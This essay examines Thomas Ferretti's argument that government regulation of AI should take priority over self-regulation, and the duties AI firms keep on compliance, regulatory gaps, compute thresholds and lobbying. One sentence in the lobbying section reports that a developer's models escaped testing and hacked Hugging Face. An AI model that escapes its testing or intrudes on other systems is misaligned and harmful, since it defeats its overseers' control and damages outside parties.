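# Thomas Ferretti on what AI firms still owe when government regulates

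## Why Ferretti puts government first, and what he leaves to firms

Thomas Ferretti is a philosopher who works on the ethics of business and of artificial intelligence (AI). His University of Greenwich staff page, *Dr Thomas Ferretti*, lists two 2022 articles on the American political philosopher John Rawls, work on the gig economy and worker cooperatives, and a current project on ethical guidelines for AI in the workplace. He has asked whether it is mainly up to governments or to the companies that build and use an AI system to set limits when the system threatens privacy, free speech or a fair distribution of income.

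Ferretti (2021) argues in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* that binding rules made by a government and backed with sanctions (hard regulation) should take priority over rules and commitments that firms adopt and enforce on themselves (self-regulation). He summarized the argument the same year in a Justice Everywhere blog post, *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*.

After government has taken on the main responsibility for justice, firms still have moral duties, called residual duties. Regulators leave many choices to firms, and firms in countries without AI law make nearly all such choices themselves. How demanding a firm's residual duties are depends on why government has the main responsibility.

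### The division of moral labor

Ferretti starts from an idea he credits to Rawls and other liberal philosophers of the late twentieth century. Because people in modern societies disagree about morality, the principles that guide someone's private life need not be the ones that govern shared institutions. In the same tradition, Samuel Scheffler argues for a division of moral labor in which public institutions secure justice, while individuals and firms mainly support those institutions and follow their rules. Ferretti applies this idea to business and AI and calls this an institutionalist approach.

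Taxes show how the division works. A nurse who pays income tax does not have to work out which of her poorer neighbors has the best claim on her salary, or how large the claim is, because tax law and the welfare offices deal with that. She can spend the rest of her salary on her children, her church or a motorbike, and her neighbor can spend his money quite differently. Rawls wrote that people can live this way if they know that elsewhere "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made". Background justice is the fairness of the general conditions under which people earn, trade and bargain. Scheffler calls the division "a strategy for accommodating diverse values".

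The nurse's duties are light, but Ferretti holds that private agents have to maintain just institutions as well as follow the rules. He mentions voting alongside paying taxes and stopping at red lights. The duties are also light only if institutions work. If the tax office is corrupt, or there is no welfare system, nobody is making the corrections and the nurse has no basis for a clear conscience. Both points apply to companies too.

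### Three arguments for government

Ferretti lists legitimacy first. People disagree, often in good faith, about the proper use of AI. Anyone who imposes one answer on everybody exercises power over those who reject it, and so needs a procedure that those people could also accept. Democratic governments have such procedures and are better placed than companies to ensure publicity, transparency and accountability. Contested principles should therefore be decided democratically.

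In a July 2021 post for *LSE Business Review*, Ferretti's examples of the procedures he had in mind included consultations led by UNESCO, the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and government initiatives in Britain, Canada and Europe. These are looser than legislation. The Montreal Declaration, for example, came out of a university and is not binding. Legitimacy alone seems to support public deliberation over companies deciding alone, but the case for hard regulation needs a further argument about compliance.

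Ferretti uses Facebook to illustrate the need for legitimacy. When he wrote, the company used neural networks to classify every post and picture and determine whether to remove it as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. Few people want terrorist propaganda to stay up, but people disagree about much of the rest. Removing material that many consider harmless can undermine free speech, given how much speech the platform can amplify or silence. Ferretti concludes that Facebook's principles should "perhaps" come from legitimate decision procedures.

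Later events fit Ferretti's case rather well. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations and would "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as Kayyali (2025) reports in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. On Ferretti's premises, whether the change helps free speech or harassers, it is objectionable because a company changed the rules for a large part of public speech on its own authority. Meta's Oversight Board reviews moderation decisions, but Meta set it up. *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, treats the board as one of several industry efforts that fill gaps in public rules in "potentially self-interested ways that lack democratic oversight".

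Still, content moderation is an awkward example, because a government that tells platforms which lawful speech to remove creates its own free speech problem, possibly a worse one. The "perhaps" therefore seems justified.

Public procedures can also be lopsided. Anderson's 2022 workshop paper, *Some Ethical Reflections on the EU AI Act*, examines the consultation on the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Anderson cites Ferretti for the view that private agents should help governments legislate on AI, but doubts that the result deserves to be called ethical. Citizens took part but were not a majority. Most of the business participants were large enterprises, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Intel and Qualcomm, which have far more money and legal expertise than an ordinary citizen. In an Australian poll that Anderson takes as a rough guide to Europe, 61 percent of people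 had a low understanding of AI issues.

Anderson puts this as a dilemma. If the large firms outweighed everyone else, the process was not very democratic. If officials somehow corrected for the imbalance, the process was democratic, but adding up interests favors one moral theory, utilitarianism, over its rivals, and so gives the law no neutral ethical backing. The point about utilitarianism should not trouble Ferretti much, since he wants a fair way to settle disagreement and does not need the outcome to be correct according to every moral theory. The point about large firms is more serious, because he advises companies to help governments write the rules, which is where large firms' influence matters.

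The argument from stability is about whether people keep to a principle once they have chosen it. Ferretti's example is privacy. AI makes it easier to exploit large, sensitive datasets such as medical records, so a firm that holds back gives up something its rivals may take. Suppose, to extend his example, that ten insurers promise not to mine health data when they set prices. Each would earn more by breaking the promise while the others kept it, and each has a reason to break it early if it suspects the others. A patient whose records are with all ten needs every one of them to comply, now and in ten years' time, but new management at any of them could withdraw the promise. A government can impose the same sanctions on all ten, and Ferretti considers public coercion safer than the means private agents have of securing compliance.

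Finally, efficiency is about information and coordination, which Ferretti discusses in relation to AI's effects on the distribution of income. In the *LSE Business Review* post, he thought some of the alarm about automation unwarranted, because falling prices in automated sectors leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, which creates work. But he still expected some people to lose out, and his argument depends only on that. A firm that automates its call center knows its own wage bill but not the total layoffs across the region or which skills employers there will want in five years, and it cannot raise taxes to pay for retraining. Governments can pool that information, and Ferretti assigns them unemployment benefits, retraining programs and public investment. Hundreds of separate company schemes would help some workers twice and miss others. Ferretti writes that private agents who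 pursue justice by such means would "delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst".

All three arguments concern what governments are able to do. Ferretti claims only that governments are the best instruments "in many cases", and only "in principle (if not yet in practice)". The qualification in parentheses matters because a government may lack the abilities the arguments assume. The legitimacy argument does not support a dictatorship. A privacy regulator with no staff does not secure compliance, and a ministry that does not understand the technology can coordinate little. Where a government lacks the relevant capacity, a firm has less reason to leave the matter to it but has a reason to help it acquire that capacity. Most of what Ferretti asks of firms in such conditions follows from this.

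### Objections to dividing the labor

The legal philosopher Liam Murphy attacked the division in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1999). Murphy thinks the same basic principles apply to institutions and to people. He sees institutions only as tools for achieving justice, though usually the best ones, and thinks anyone with a duty to promote just institutions must care about the ends they serve. This view hardly changes what anyone should do under a decent tax system, but it changes a lot in an unjust society, where a rich person may do more good by giving money directly to people in need than by campaigning for a better welfare state. Murphy finds it implausible that justice would still require her to campaign.

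Onora O'Neill's *Agents of Justice* (2001) starts from states that are weak or unjust. O'Neill separates primary agents of justice, which can decide how to build principles of justice into institutions, from secondary agents, which contribute mainly by complying with what the primary agents require. This distinction makes sense when the state is competent. When it isn't, a multinational company may be able to insist on safe workplaces or environmental standards that local law does not require, and O'Neill would not accept "justice is the state's business" as an excuse for failing to do so.

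In the Justice Everywhere post, Ferretti acknowledges Murphy and O'Neill but replies that his three arguments remain convincing. This only partly answers Murphy, who can accept that stability and efficiency are reasons to prefer government as a tool wherever those arguments hold. The legitimacy argument is harder for Murphy to accommodate. It holds that a company lacks the standing to impose an outcome by its own decree on people who disagree, even if that outcome would be fairer, and Murphy's view of institutions as tools leaves little room for this. Ferretti concedes O'Neill's main point, because he accepts that private agents should take on more when governments are unfair, absent or ineffective. They still disagree about what those agents should do first.

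Ted Lechterman, a political theorist at IE in Spain, claims in the conference paper *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* that, for AI, this division needs "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system". Rawls applied principles of justice to the basic structure of society, the way its major institutions combine to shape people's rights and opportunities. On the traditional view, a technology is not part of the basic structure, so its makers need not promote equality or ask for democratic input, and may be illegitimately taking over public responsibilities if they try. Lechterman contrasts this view with that of writers who think AI is now so entwined with economic and political life that the principles should apply directly to AI models or to the people who train them. Some of these writers want popular input in the training process itself.

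The central question is whether a very widely used AI model belongs to the basic structure. If it does, its developer is less like the nurse paying her taxes and more like an institution with public functions, and obeying the law is not enough. That still doesn't justify leaving matters to the developer's own code of ethics. By Ferretti's legitimacy argument, the more a model shapes people's opportunities, the more objectionable it is for its owner to choose the principles alone. Ferretti has continued to emphasise the role of institutions. The University of Greenwich page lists two talks from 2024 titled *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks of AI*. Value alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

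### When government fails

A justice failure occurs when public institutions do not secure the justice that the division of moral labor assigns to them. The business ethicist Abraham Singer has used the term to argue that firms should not profit from injustice. Ferretti asks what a firm should do about the failure itself. With a new technology, the failure is usually that products reach the public before legislators have dealt with them. Ferretti grants that obeying the law is then no longer enough, and that until regulation catches up, businesses "seem to have no choice but to self-regulate".

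Ferretti nevertheless ranks improving public institutions and regulation as the first-best strategy. He describes three ways firms can do this: they can work to make a government more legitimate where it falls short, support the rapid adoption of binding legislation so that the whole industry complies quickly, and give lawmakers the information they need to update the rules. Each improves a government capacity that one of his arguments relies on. The second-best strategy, pursuing justice by weaker means such as self-regulation, is permissible only when the first-best strategy "is not possible".

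"Not possible" is more sensibly read loosely, so that the ranking governs where a firm puts its main effort and what it may offer as a solution. Suppose a company will release a hiring tool next month, in a country whose parliament needs three years to pass a law. The company can and should test the tool for racial bias in the meantime, so long as it does not present the tests as a reason to drop the bill. On a strict reading, the company may not yet set its own limits on the tool, because supporting the bill is plainly possible. That is absurd, since the testing wrongs nobody. The abstract of the 2021 article supports the looser reading, because Ferretti there makes helping governments build adequate regulation the "ethical priority" of businesses, and a priority leaves room for other things.

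Calling self-regulation "permissible" when public reform is hopeless is also a weak claim, because it does not mean that a firm must regulate itself. Murphy and O'Neill would want that stronger claim. Ferretti comes close to it when he writes that private agents "should take on more responsibility" under such conditions, though he does not specify how much.

Other institutionalists expect more from firms' internal organization. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025) observe that the many non-binding codes seem to have done little to change practice inside AI organizations. They agree with Ferretti that binding law is necessary, but they also want AI ethics to shape how organizations make decisions. They reject the charge that it can lead only to ethics washing, the use of ethical language or offices to look responsible while avoiding change or regulation. They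 treat law and internal reform as parts of one program, whereas Ferretti puts law first.

### The residual duties

Ferretti tells firms to respect the law where adequate regulation exists. The division of moral labor adds a duty to maintain just institutions, but what this requires of an AI company must be inferred from his premises. If rules get their authority from a democratic decision, a company sets that decision aside when it follows a rule's wording but defeats its spirit, meaning the public purpose it was adopted to serve. A company also fails to maintain just institutions if it searches for regulatory gaps, where no current rule covers conduct that threatens an interest the law should protect, or if it lobbies to leave the regulator ignorant or powerless.

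| State of the law | What the firm owes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Respect the law | Ferretti's own statement |
| Adequate | Help maintain just institutions | Ferretti's account of the division of moral labor |
| Adequate | Follow the spirit of the rules, do not exploit regulatory gaps, do not lobby in ways that undermine public oversight | Inference from the duty to maintain just institutions |
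| Missing or defective | Help governments build adequate regulation, as the first priority | Ferretti's first-best strategy |
| Missing or defective, with public reform not possible | No fixed duty: self-regulation becomes permissible | Ferretti's second-best strategy |

Firms will often fall into more than one row. A data protection law may be adequate for nearly everything a company does with its customers' records but fail to cover one new use of them. The company must still respect the law in its other uses, but for the new one it is in the position of an unregulated firm and owes lawmakers help in closing the gap.

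## Following the spirit of rules and not exploiting their gaps

Suppose a law requires a health app to get patients' consent before it shares their records. One company puts the consent request on the ninth screen, in gray type, above a button that most people press without reading. It has followed the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose, which was to let patients decide. Another company shares no records but trains a model on them and sells the model to insurers, who can use it to work out which applicants probably have diabetes. If no rule covers the sale of such a model, this company has found a regulatory gap rather than evaded a rule.

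The duty not to exploit gaps in rules is harder to defend than the duty to follow their spirit, because it requires more judgment from the firm. The duty to follow the spirit of a rule applies to the consent screen. A legislature has already decided that patients should choose who sees their records, so the app's maker only has to ask whether they really did choose. The duty about gaps applies to the diabetes model, about which nobody with public authority has decided anything. Its maker has to conclude on its own that the law ought to protect people from this use, and Ferretti would rather leave that kind of conclusion to governments.

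Ferretti's reasoning about why government comes first counts against the company with the ninth-screen request, even though the company could claim to "respect the law", as he asks, and to "follow the rules", as he puts it in the Justice Everywhere post.

### Why the wording is not enough

Ferretti's legitimacy argument is that contested questions should be left to public procedures. When a parliament requires consent, it settles a dispute between people who want medical data to flow freely and people who want patients to control it. A company that obtains the data without real consent reopens the dispute and decides it alone, in its own favor. It makes little difference to the patients that the company broke no rule.

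In *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Ferretti comes close to this conclusion. He wants the public to scrutinize how businesses use AI, to make sure that agreed principles are "adequately interpreted and implemented in practice". Adequate interpretation seems to require more than literal compliance. But this is a check on firms by the public, so a firm's own duty to follow the spirit of rules still has to rest on its general duty to maintain just institutions.

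A lawyer might answer that members of parliament back a law for different, sometimes incompatible reasons, so the text is the only thing the majority approved. The stated aims of the European Union's AI Act, for example, include both a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. A company that claims to know the spirit of such a law may be choosing the aim it prefers.

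This is a good objection to treating every law as if its purpose were maximum protection. The spirit of a compromise includes its terms, so a small firm that uses an exemption for small firms is not cheating anyone. But the objection doesn't help the company with the ninth-screen request. Even the members who wanted a weaker rule were bargaining over when patients should get to choose, not for a request that nobody reads. A firm can often tell when no party to the compromise could have meant to allow a result. When it can't tell, because reasonable supporters of the law could have disagreed about the result, it may follow the wording.

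Firms can also object that they lacked fair notice. People should be able to find out what the law demands before they act, and it seems unfair to tell a company afterwards that it followed the text but violated an unwritten purpose. This is a strong argument against fines. Ferretti has his own reason to accept it, since he wants compliance to be stable, and firms can't reliably comply with rules they have to guess at. Courts should therefore stay fairly close to the text. But a moral duty carries no fine, and firms that evade a rule usually know its purpose. To design a consent screen that patients will skip, someone has to understand what the screen is for. A start-up that honestly misreads an obscure clause breaches no duty.

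Binding rules also give firms more specific guidance than the ethical codes that came before them. Maclure and Morin-Martel argue in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn* that such rules help settle what high-level ethical principles mean. A designer learns more from a consent rule than from "respect privacy", because the rule specifies whose choice counts and about what, even if its wording has gaps.

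The hardest objection is that a company that writes an honest consent screen when its competitors don't will collect less data, sell a worse product and perhaps lose its customers to them, in which case the patients are no better off. The American economist Milton Friedman made a principled version of this complaint in a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*. He held that a business has one social responsibility, to increase its profits "so long as it stays within the rules of the game". In his view, managers work for the owners, and a manager who gives up lawful profit for the public good is spending other people's money on a cause they didn't choose, much like an official who levies a tax without being elected.

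On that last point, Friedman is surprisingly close to Ferretti. Both are suspicious of executives who take on public tasks without a public mandate. They differ over what a company may do when the rules have gaps, though Friedman's text is less permissive than his reputation suggests. His rules of the game exclude deception and fraud, and he mentions ethical custom alongside the law. The ninth-screen request probably fails on his terms as well. A workaround that deceives nobody might pass, and answering that case requires asking why society lets companies pursue profit.

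### Heath and Singer on profiting from failure

The philosopher Joseph Heath answers that question with what he calls the market failures approach, which Singer (2016) sets out and then extends in *Justice Failure*. When firms compete for profit, prices move toward the level at which supply meets demand, and fewer resources go into things nobody wants. On this view, profit is good only because of this effect, and shareholders' interests have no special moral weight.

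Markets often fail to work this way. A factory may earn money by polluting a river, or a seller may know about defects that buyers can't see. The law corrects some of these market failures, but it can't sensibly correct all of them, because rules cost money to write and enforce, and Heath points out that the costs can easily exceed the gains. Lawmakers may therefore leave harmful conduct legal for good reasons, without approving of it. Heath writes that where the law leaves such gaps, "the ethical firm does not seek to profit from market failure".

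Heath turns this into a list of ten requirements. For instance, firms should minimize the harms they impose on outsiders, narrow the gap between what they know and what customers know, and compete only on price and quality. They also shouldn't oppose regulation that would correct a market imperfection when they lobby. Singer also quotes a test from the business ethicist Wayne Norman, under which a firm shouldn't do something that isn't yet illegal if there are "clearly identifiable reasons" why it should be.

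Friedman's metaphor looks weaker after this. Singer compares business to football, where tackling is acceptable because of what the game is for. If the rules reward steroid use or cause long-term head injuries, the game is failing by its own standards, and a player who gains from that failure can't use the game to justify his conduct. Similarly, a company whose profit comes from a market failure can't appeal to the benefits of competition, because its profit isn't producing them.

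However, Heath's approach gives surprisingly little reason to object to the diabetes model. Economists usually call it a market failure when insurance applicants know more about their health than the insurer does, and the model reduces that difference. One could still object to how the company used the patients' records. But most people would dislike the model because sick applicants will pay more or get no cover, which is a complaint about fairness.

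Singer extends Heath's view to deal with this. Heath lets business concentrate on efficiency because he assumes that the state looks after equality. Similarly, a theorem in welfare economics holds that, under idealized conditions, a government can reach any efficient distribution it prefers by redistributing people's starting resources and then letting the market run. Actual welfare states fall well short of this. Singer argues that anyone who takes market failures seriously should take state failures seriously too. Managers should therefore avoid profiting from structural injustices or making them worse and, more idealistically, should help redress them. Selling the model to insurers in a country that leaves diabetics without affordable cover looks like profiting from such an injustice.

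Singer's aims are closer to Ferretti's, since both care about distribution as well as efficiency. But Heath's narrower duty fits the legitimacy argument better. People argue about how much a polluted river matters, but few deny that pollution harms people who never agreed to it. Political parties disagree, however, about whether it is unjust to charge sick people more for insurance, and a company that acts on Singer's principle has to take a side.

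Neither version removes the problem of competition from rivals. Singer admits that much of what the market failures approach requires is too demanding under actual market conditions, but still holds managers to a more basic requirement not to obstruct efforts to build a system in which they could meet the rest. Ferretti can't easily ask for more, because his stability argument implies that voluntary restraint will break down. It seems sensible to say that a serious competitive disadvantage can excuse a firm from part of the duty. The workaround is still unfair, though, and the firm still has reason to want the rule tightened for everyone.

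### Does private judgment come back in?

To some extent it does. A company that declines to sell the diabetes model has decided for itself that the law should protect people it currently leaves exposed, and Ferretti argued for government partly on the grounds that companies shouldn't decide such things.

But declining to sell is different from writing a rule. It leaves insurers and their applicants where they were, and parliament can still permit or ban the product. Suppose the company instead publishes a code that lets insurers buy the model only to offer discounts, and sets up a panel to hear complaints from rejected applicants. The company is then settling a disputed question for people who had no say in the code, while earning money from the answer. This is self-regulation, which Ferretti ranks second. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) is more favorable to it, and supports it where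 a public agency would probably be ineffective and the firm's own rules could bring substantive improvements.

The distinction gets weaker as the company gets bigger. If a start-up won't sell a lawful diagnostic tool, a hospital can buy one elsewhere, but if the only supplier won't, the refusal works much like a ban that nobody voted for. A dominant firm that holds back should therefore say so publicly and treat its decision as provisional. It can also limit its discretion by borrowing from the nearest public rule instead of inventing one, which is often possible in AI because lawmakers have usually regulated something similar.

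### Protective technology as a workaround

Some of the most effective ways around a rule are also good engineering. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) take their method from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 analyzed how the developers of file-sharing networks such as Napster and KaZaA designed software to get around copyright law. Wu distinguished avoidance, which lowers the expected cost of existing law, from change, which secures more favorable law in future. Yew and Judge apply this distinction to six AI technologies and practices, comparing how companies present each one with its effect on regulation.

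They list encryption, synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and decentralized methods under avoidance. One such method is federated learning, which trains a model across many devices or servers without gathering the data in one place. They list open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques under change. Companies can use the second group to steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards, which is closer to lobbying than to evasion.

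Encryption shows how the comparison works. Meta presented its decision to encrypt Facebook Messenger end to end by default as a matter of privacy, safety and security. Because the company can't read messages encrypted this way, it also avoids the expense of answering subpoenas for their contents and some difficult decisions about moderation. Google openly drew a similar connection when the EU consulted on its draft AI Act. It wanted developers to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and noted that doing so would make it hard to demonstrate compliance with the draft's dataset requirements or to give direct access to datasets.

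Yew and Judge don't argue that the protections are fake. Their evidence is mostly incentives and public statements, which can show that a technology reduces a company's legal exposure but not that the company adopted it for that reason. This matters less than one might expect for the duty to follow the spirit of a rule, because the duty concerns the rule's purpose, which a company can serve from selfish motives. If a privacy law exists so that companies know less about people, a messaging service that can't read its users' messages serves the law's purpose, even if the legal department suggested the design to save money.

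Synthetic data is a harder case. Suppose a company generates artificial patient files from real ones so that it doesn't have to ask the patients. If the law's only aim was to prevent exposure, and nobody can identify the patients from the artificial files, the company has respected that aim. If the law also aimed to give patients a say over what others do with their records, they have lost that say. A firm therefore has to look at what the particular rule is for before it can claim that its technology honors the rule.

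### Staying under a compute threshold

Yew and Judge also mention work by the AI researcher Sara Hooker on how techniques like federated learning could get around limits based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The best-known such limit is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so counts as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

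A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Suppose two firms each plan a model with 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25

That is three times the threshold. Firm A cuts its plan to 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which lowers its compute to 9 × 10^24, a tenth below the threshold, and makes its model noticeably less capable. Even if Firm A did this purely to escape the extra duties, it has done nothing wrong, because lawmakers used compute as a rough stand-in for capability and Firm A has given up capability.

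Firm B also trains at 9 × 10^24. It then has the model perform far more computation each time it answers a question, which happens after training and so doesn't add to the total. Suppose this makes the model perform as well as the abandoned larger one would have, and puts it among the most advanced on the market. The model then has the capability that worried lawmakers, even though its training computation is below the threshold. There is nothing wrong with reaching that capability with less training computation. But Firm B would defeat the purpose of the rule if it used the threshold as a reason to skip the tests, because the tests address what a capable model can do, however its developer built it.

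In this case the drafters wrote much of the rule's spirit into its text. The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption, and the underlying criterion is capability. A developer whose model meets that criterion must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Its criteria include benchmark results and the number of users. It can also revise the threshold itself. Splitting a training run doesn't avoid the threshold, because the total is cumulative. Three sites that each contribute 9 × 10^24 operations to one model have together used 2.7 × 10^25. If Firm B knew that its model ranked with the most advanced and didn't notify the Commission, it would probably breach the wording of the rule as well as its spirit.

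The remaining moral duty mostly concerns timing and candor. Firm B will know what its model can do months before the Commission does. If it holds back its benchmark results until someone asks, it can sell an untested model in the meantime and argue later about whether the criterion was clear. Following the spirit of the rule means handing over the results and starting the tests without waiting for a designation. The same reasoning can favor a developer. A firm that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model may use the Act's procedure to argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and doing so is not underhand.

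### Models that never leave the company

A company may also keep a very capable model in-house, where its engineers use it to write code and help design its successor. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply mainly when a company places them on the EU market. According to the recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, a developer's own model doesn't count as on the market when it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about whether designing next year's product is "essential" to that product.

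The drafters plainly thought about internal use and chose to leave it out, so the company could say that this is no gap. But the conditions they attached suggest that they left it out because they took it to be harmless to outsiders. That assumption fits a model that sorts invoices, but not one that can find security flaws in other people's software and runs with access to the company's servers. Thieves could steal such a model, or it could damage other people's systems, and the people harmed would have had no part in the decision to run it. Heath's narrow duty already covers this harm to outsiders, without any of Singer's more disputed judgments about justice. The company also doesn't have to rely on its private opinion that the risk deserves public attention, because California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to send the state summaries of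 their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The company can hold back here without giving up the model by applying to it, from the first day of internal use, the testing and security duties that the AI Act would impose on release. It would then be using a standard that a legislature has already approved instead of writing its own. But a company that waits for its tests to finish before letting engineers use the model may lose months to a rival that doesn't wait, and Singer's concession about overly demanding duties is a serious consideration in that case. Telling regulators that the model exists and what it can do is much less demanding, and lawmakers need that information to judge whether the exclusion still makes sense.

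## Lobbying and the duty to help build regulation

When a company tells lawmakers what its unreleased model can do, it helps them judge whether the law should cover such models. If it then asks them to exempt internal use, it is lobbying, and it may do both in the same meeting. Ferretti wants companies to share this kind of information, and his reasons for putting government first limit how they may lobby.

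The positive duty is Ferretti's first-best strategy of making government more legitimate, speeding up binding law and giving lawmakers "the information necessary to effectively update regulation", as he puts it in the Justice Everywhere post. The duty not to undermine public oversight is an inference, but it follows closely, because a firm that sends engineers to brief a regulator while its lobbyists get the regulator's budget cut is not maintaining just institutions.

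Companies may speak up when governments write regulation. In *LSE Business Review*, Ferretti's examples of legitimate procedures include government initiatives "bringing together all stakeholders", and companies are stakeholders. But he also warns that people who are already powerful can use new technology to become more so. AI developers often have a great deal of money and know things about their products that officials can learn only from them, so lawmakers need to hear from them but also have reason to be wary of them.

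### Informing, arguing and undermining

Suppose a bill would require outside tests of software that screens job applicants. An engineer from one vendor informs the committee that the proposed test can't detect bias against older applicants, because the sample résumés have no dates on them. Her chief executive then says in public that the tests cost too much and that small employers should be exempt. He is arguing for the company's interest, but everyone knows that, and a trade union can answer him at the same hearing.

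The vendor might also secretly fund a "job seekers' alliance" to oppose the bill. It might hide its own finding that the software rejects older applicants. If the bill passed anyway, it might lobby to cut the inspectorate to two people. These activities undermine oversight, and the vendor could do all of them legally.

Ferretti's three arguments for government could be turned into a test for lobbying, though this goes beyond what he says and he might not accept it. One would ask whether an activity distorts the democratic procedure, as the fake alliance does (legitimacy), whether it weakens enforcement (stability), and whether it withholds information that government needs or blocks coordination (efficiency).

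The question about enforcement has to be applied carefully, or any request for a lighter rule would fail the test. A company that wants a maximum fine of $5 million instead of $10 million is arguing about the content of the law. If it wants nobody to have the power to fine it, it is attacking the government's ability to secure compliance at all. The test won't settle every case in between, such as a fine so small that firms treat it as a fee.

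### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters wanted to spare companies from differing state rules, but the bill contained no federal AI safety law to replace them.

Congress is elected and may override state law (preemption), so the moratorium was not illegitimate simply because it took power from the states. Putting it in a huge budget bill was more questionable. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known the provision was there. The clearest problem, though, was enforcement, because the moratorium would have suspended binding rules for a decade in return for nothing.

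OpenAI had made a related proposal to the White House that March. It suggested a voluntary partnership in which AI companies would work with the federal government and get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It argued that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. OpenAI made this case publicly, and the partnership might have given officials information they lacked. But it would have replaced enforceable state rules with cooperation that a company could withdraw, which Ferretti warns against in his stability argument.

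Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* in June 2025. He thought it too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and objected that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He asked Congress for a transparency standard that would require developers to publish how they test for serious risks, and accepted that it could then supersede state laws. His proposal does better than the moratorium on enforcement, because it would replace the state laws it displaced with a binding federal rule. It was also convenient for Anthropic, which already published much of this material. On Ferretti's premises, that convenience is no objection to the proposal, but it gives lawmakers a reason to ask what else developers should disclose.

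Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that, after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the safety law it had opposed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that in September 2026 the company asked for rules that include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment. These requests are close to what Ferretti asks of firms, since the rules would bind the whole industry and OpenAI wanted them quickly.

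OpenAI was also expanding its policy team, which Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, linked to growing bipartisan efforts to regulate AI around the country. A larger policy team can explain a model to legislators who would otherwise misunderstand it, or it can wear them down, and its size alone is not evidence of either.

### Spending on elections

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, points out a tension in OpenAI's position. While OpenAI's top strategist was describing the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism", its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. This super PAC wants Congress to preempt state AI laws.

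This committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the time. Besides Brockman, its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The committee says it wants a national framework that keeps the United States ahead in AI. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic said it donated because large sums were already going to organizations that opposed such safeguards.

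Brockman donated his own money, so OpenAI can say that it isn't responsible for the donation. That matters less to Ferretti than it would to a lawyer, because he holds that private agents in general, individuals as well as firms, have a duty to maintain just institutions.

Election spending differs from both informing and arguing. Suppose a committee spends $2 million against a state legislator because she sponsored an AI bill, and its advertisements are all about immigration. Voters never hear the argument about AI, but her colleagues learn that sponsoring such a bill can bring heavy spending against them. The spending distorts the procedure even though it is legal and the donors' names are on file. An advertisement that names the bill and explains the objections to it is much closer to open argument.

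This reasoning applies equally to donors who want stricter regulation. The legitimacy argument is about who gets to settle a disagreement, so Anthropic can't defend a distorting advertisement by pointing out that the ad favors safety. It could better argue that if it alone stopped spending, its opponents would decide the elections. Competition can partly excuse a firm from other duties, and it may do so here. But a company that relies on this excuse should also support limits that would bind both sides, since Ferretti tells firms to improve a government's legitimacy where it falls short. The sums are likely to grow. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent in the 2026 midterms.

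### When one national law would displace stricter state laws

A company may sincerely believe that a bill is bad, or that one national law would work better than many state laws. Ferretti's premises allow it to oppose some bills on these grounds. Helping governments build "adequate regulation" can't mean supporting every safety bill, and his efficiency argument favors coordination. If ten states each require a separate audit of the same model, a small pool of qualified auditors may spend most of the year repeating one another's work.

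Sponsors of federal bills have given similar reasons. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July, with national standards for audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. One of its stated aims was to avoid a patchwork of rules, as Ripon Advance reports in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the act's plan for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

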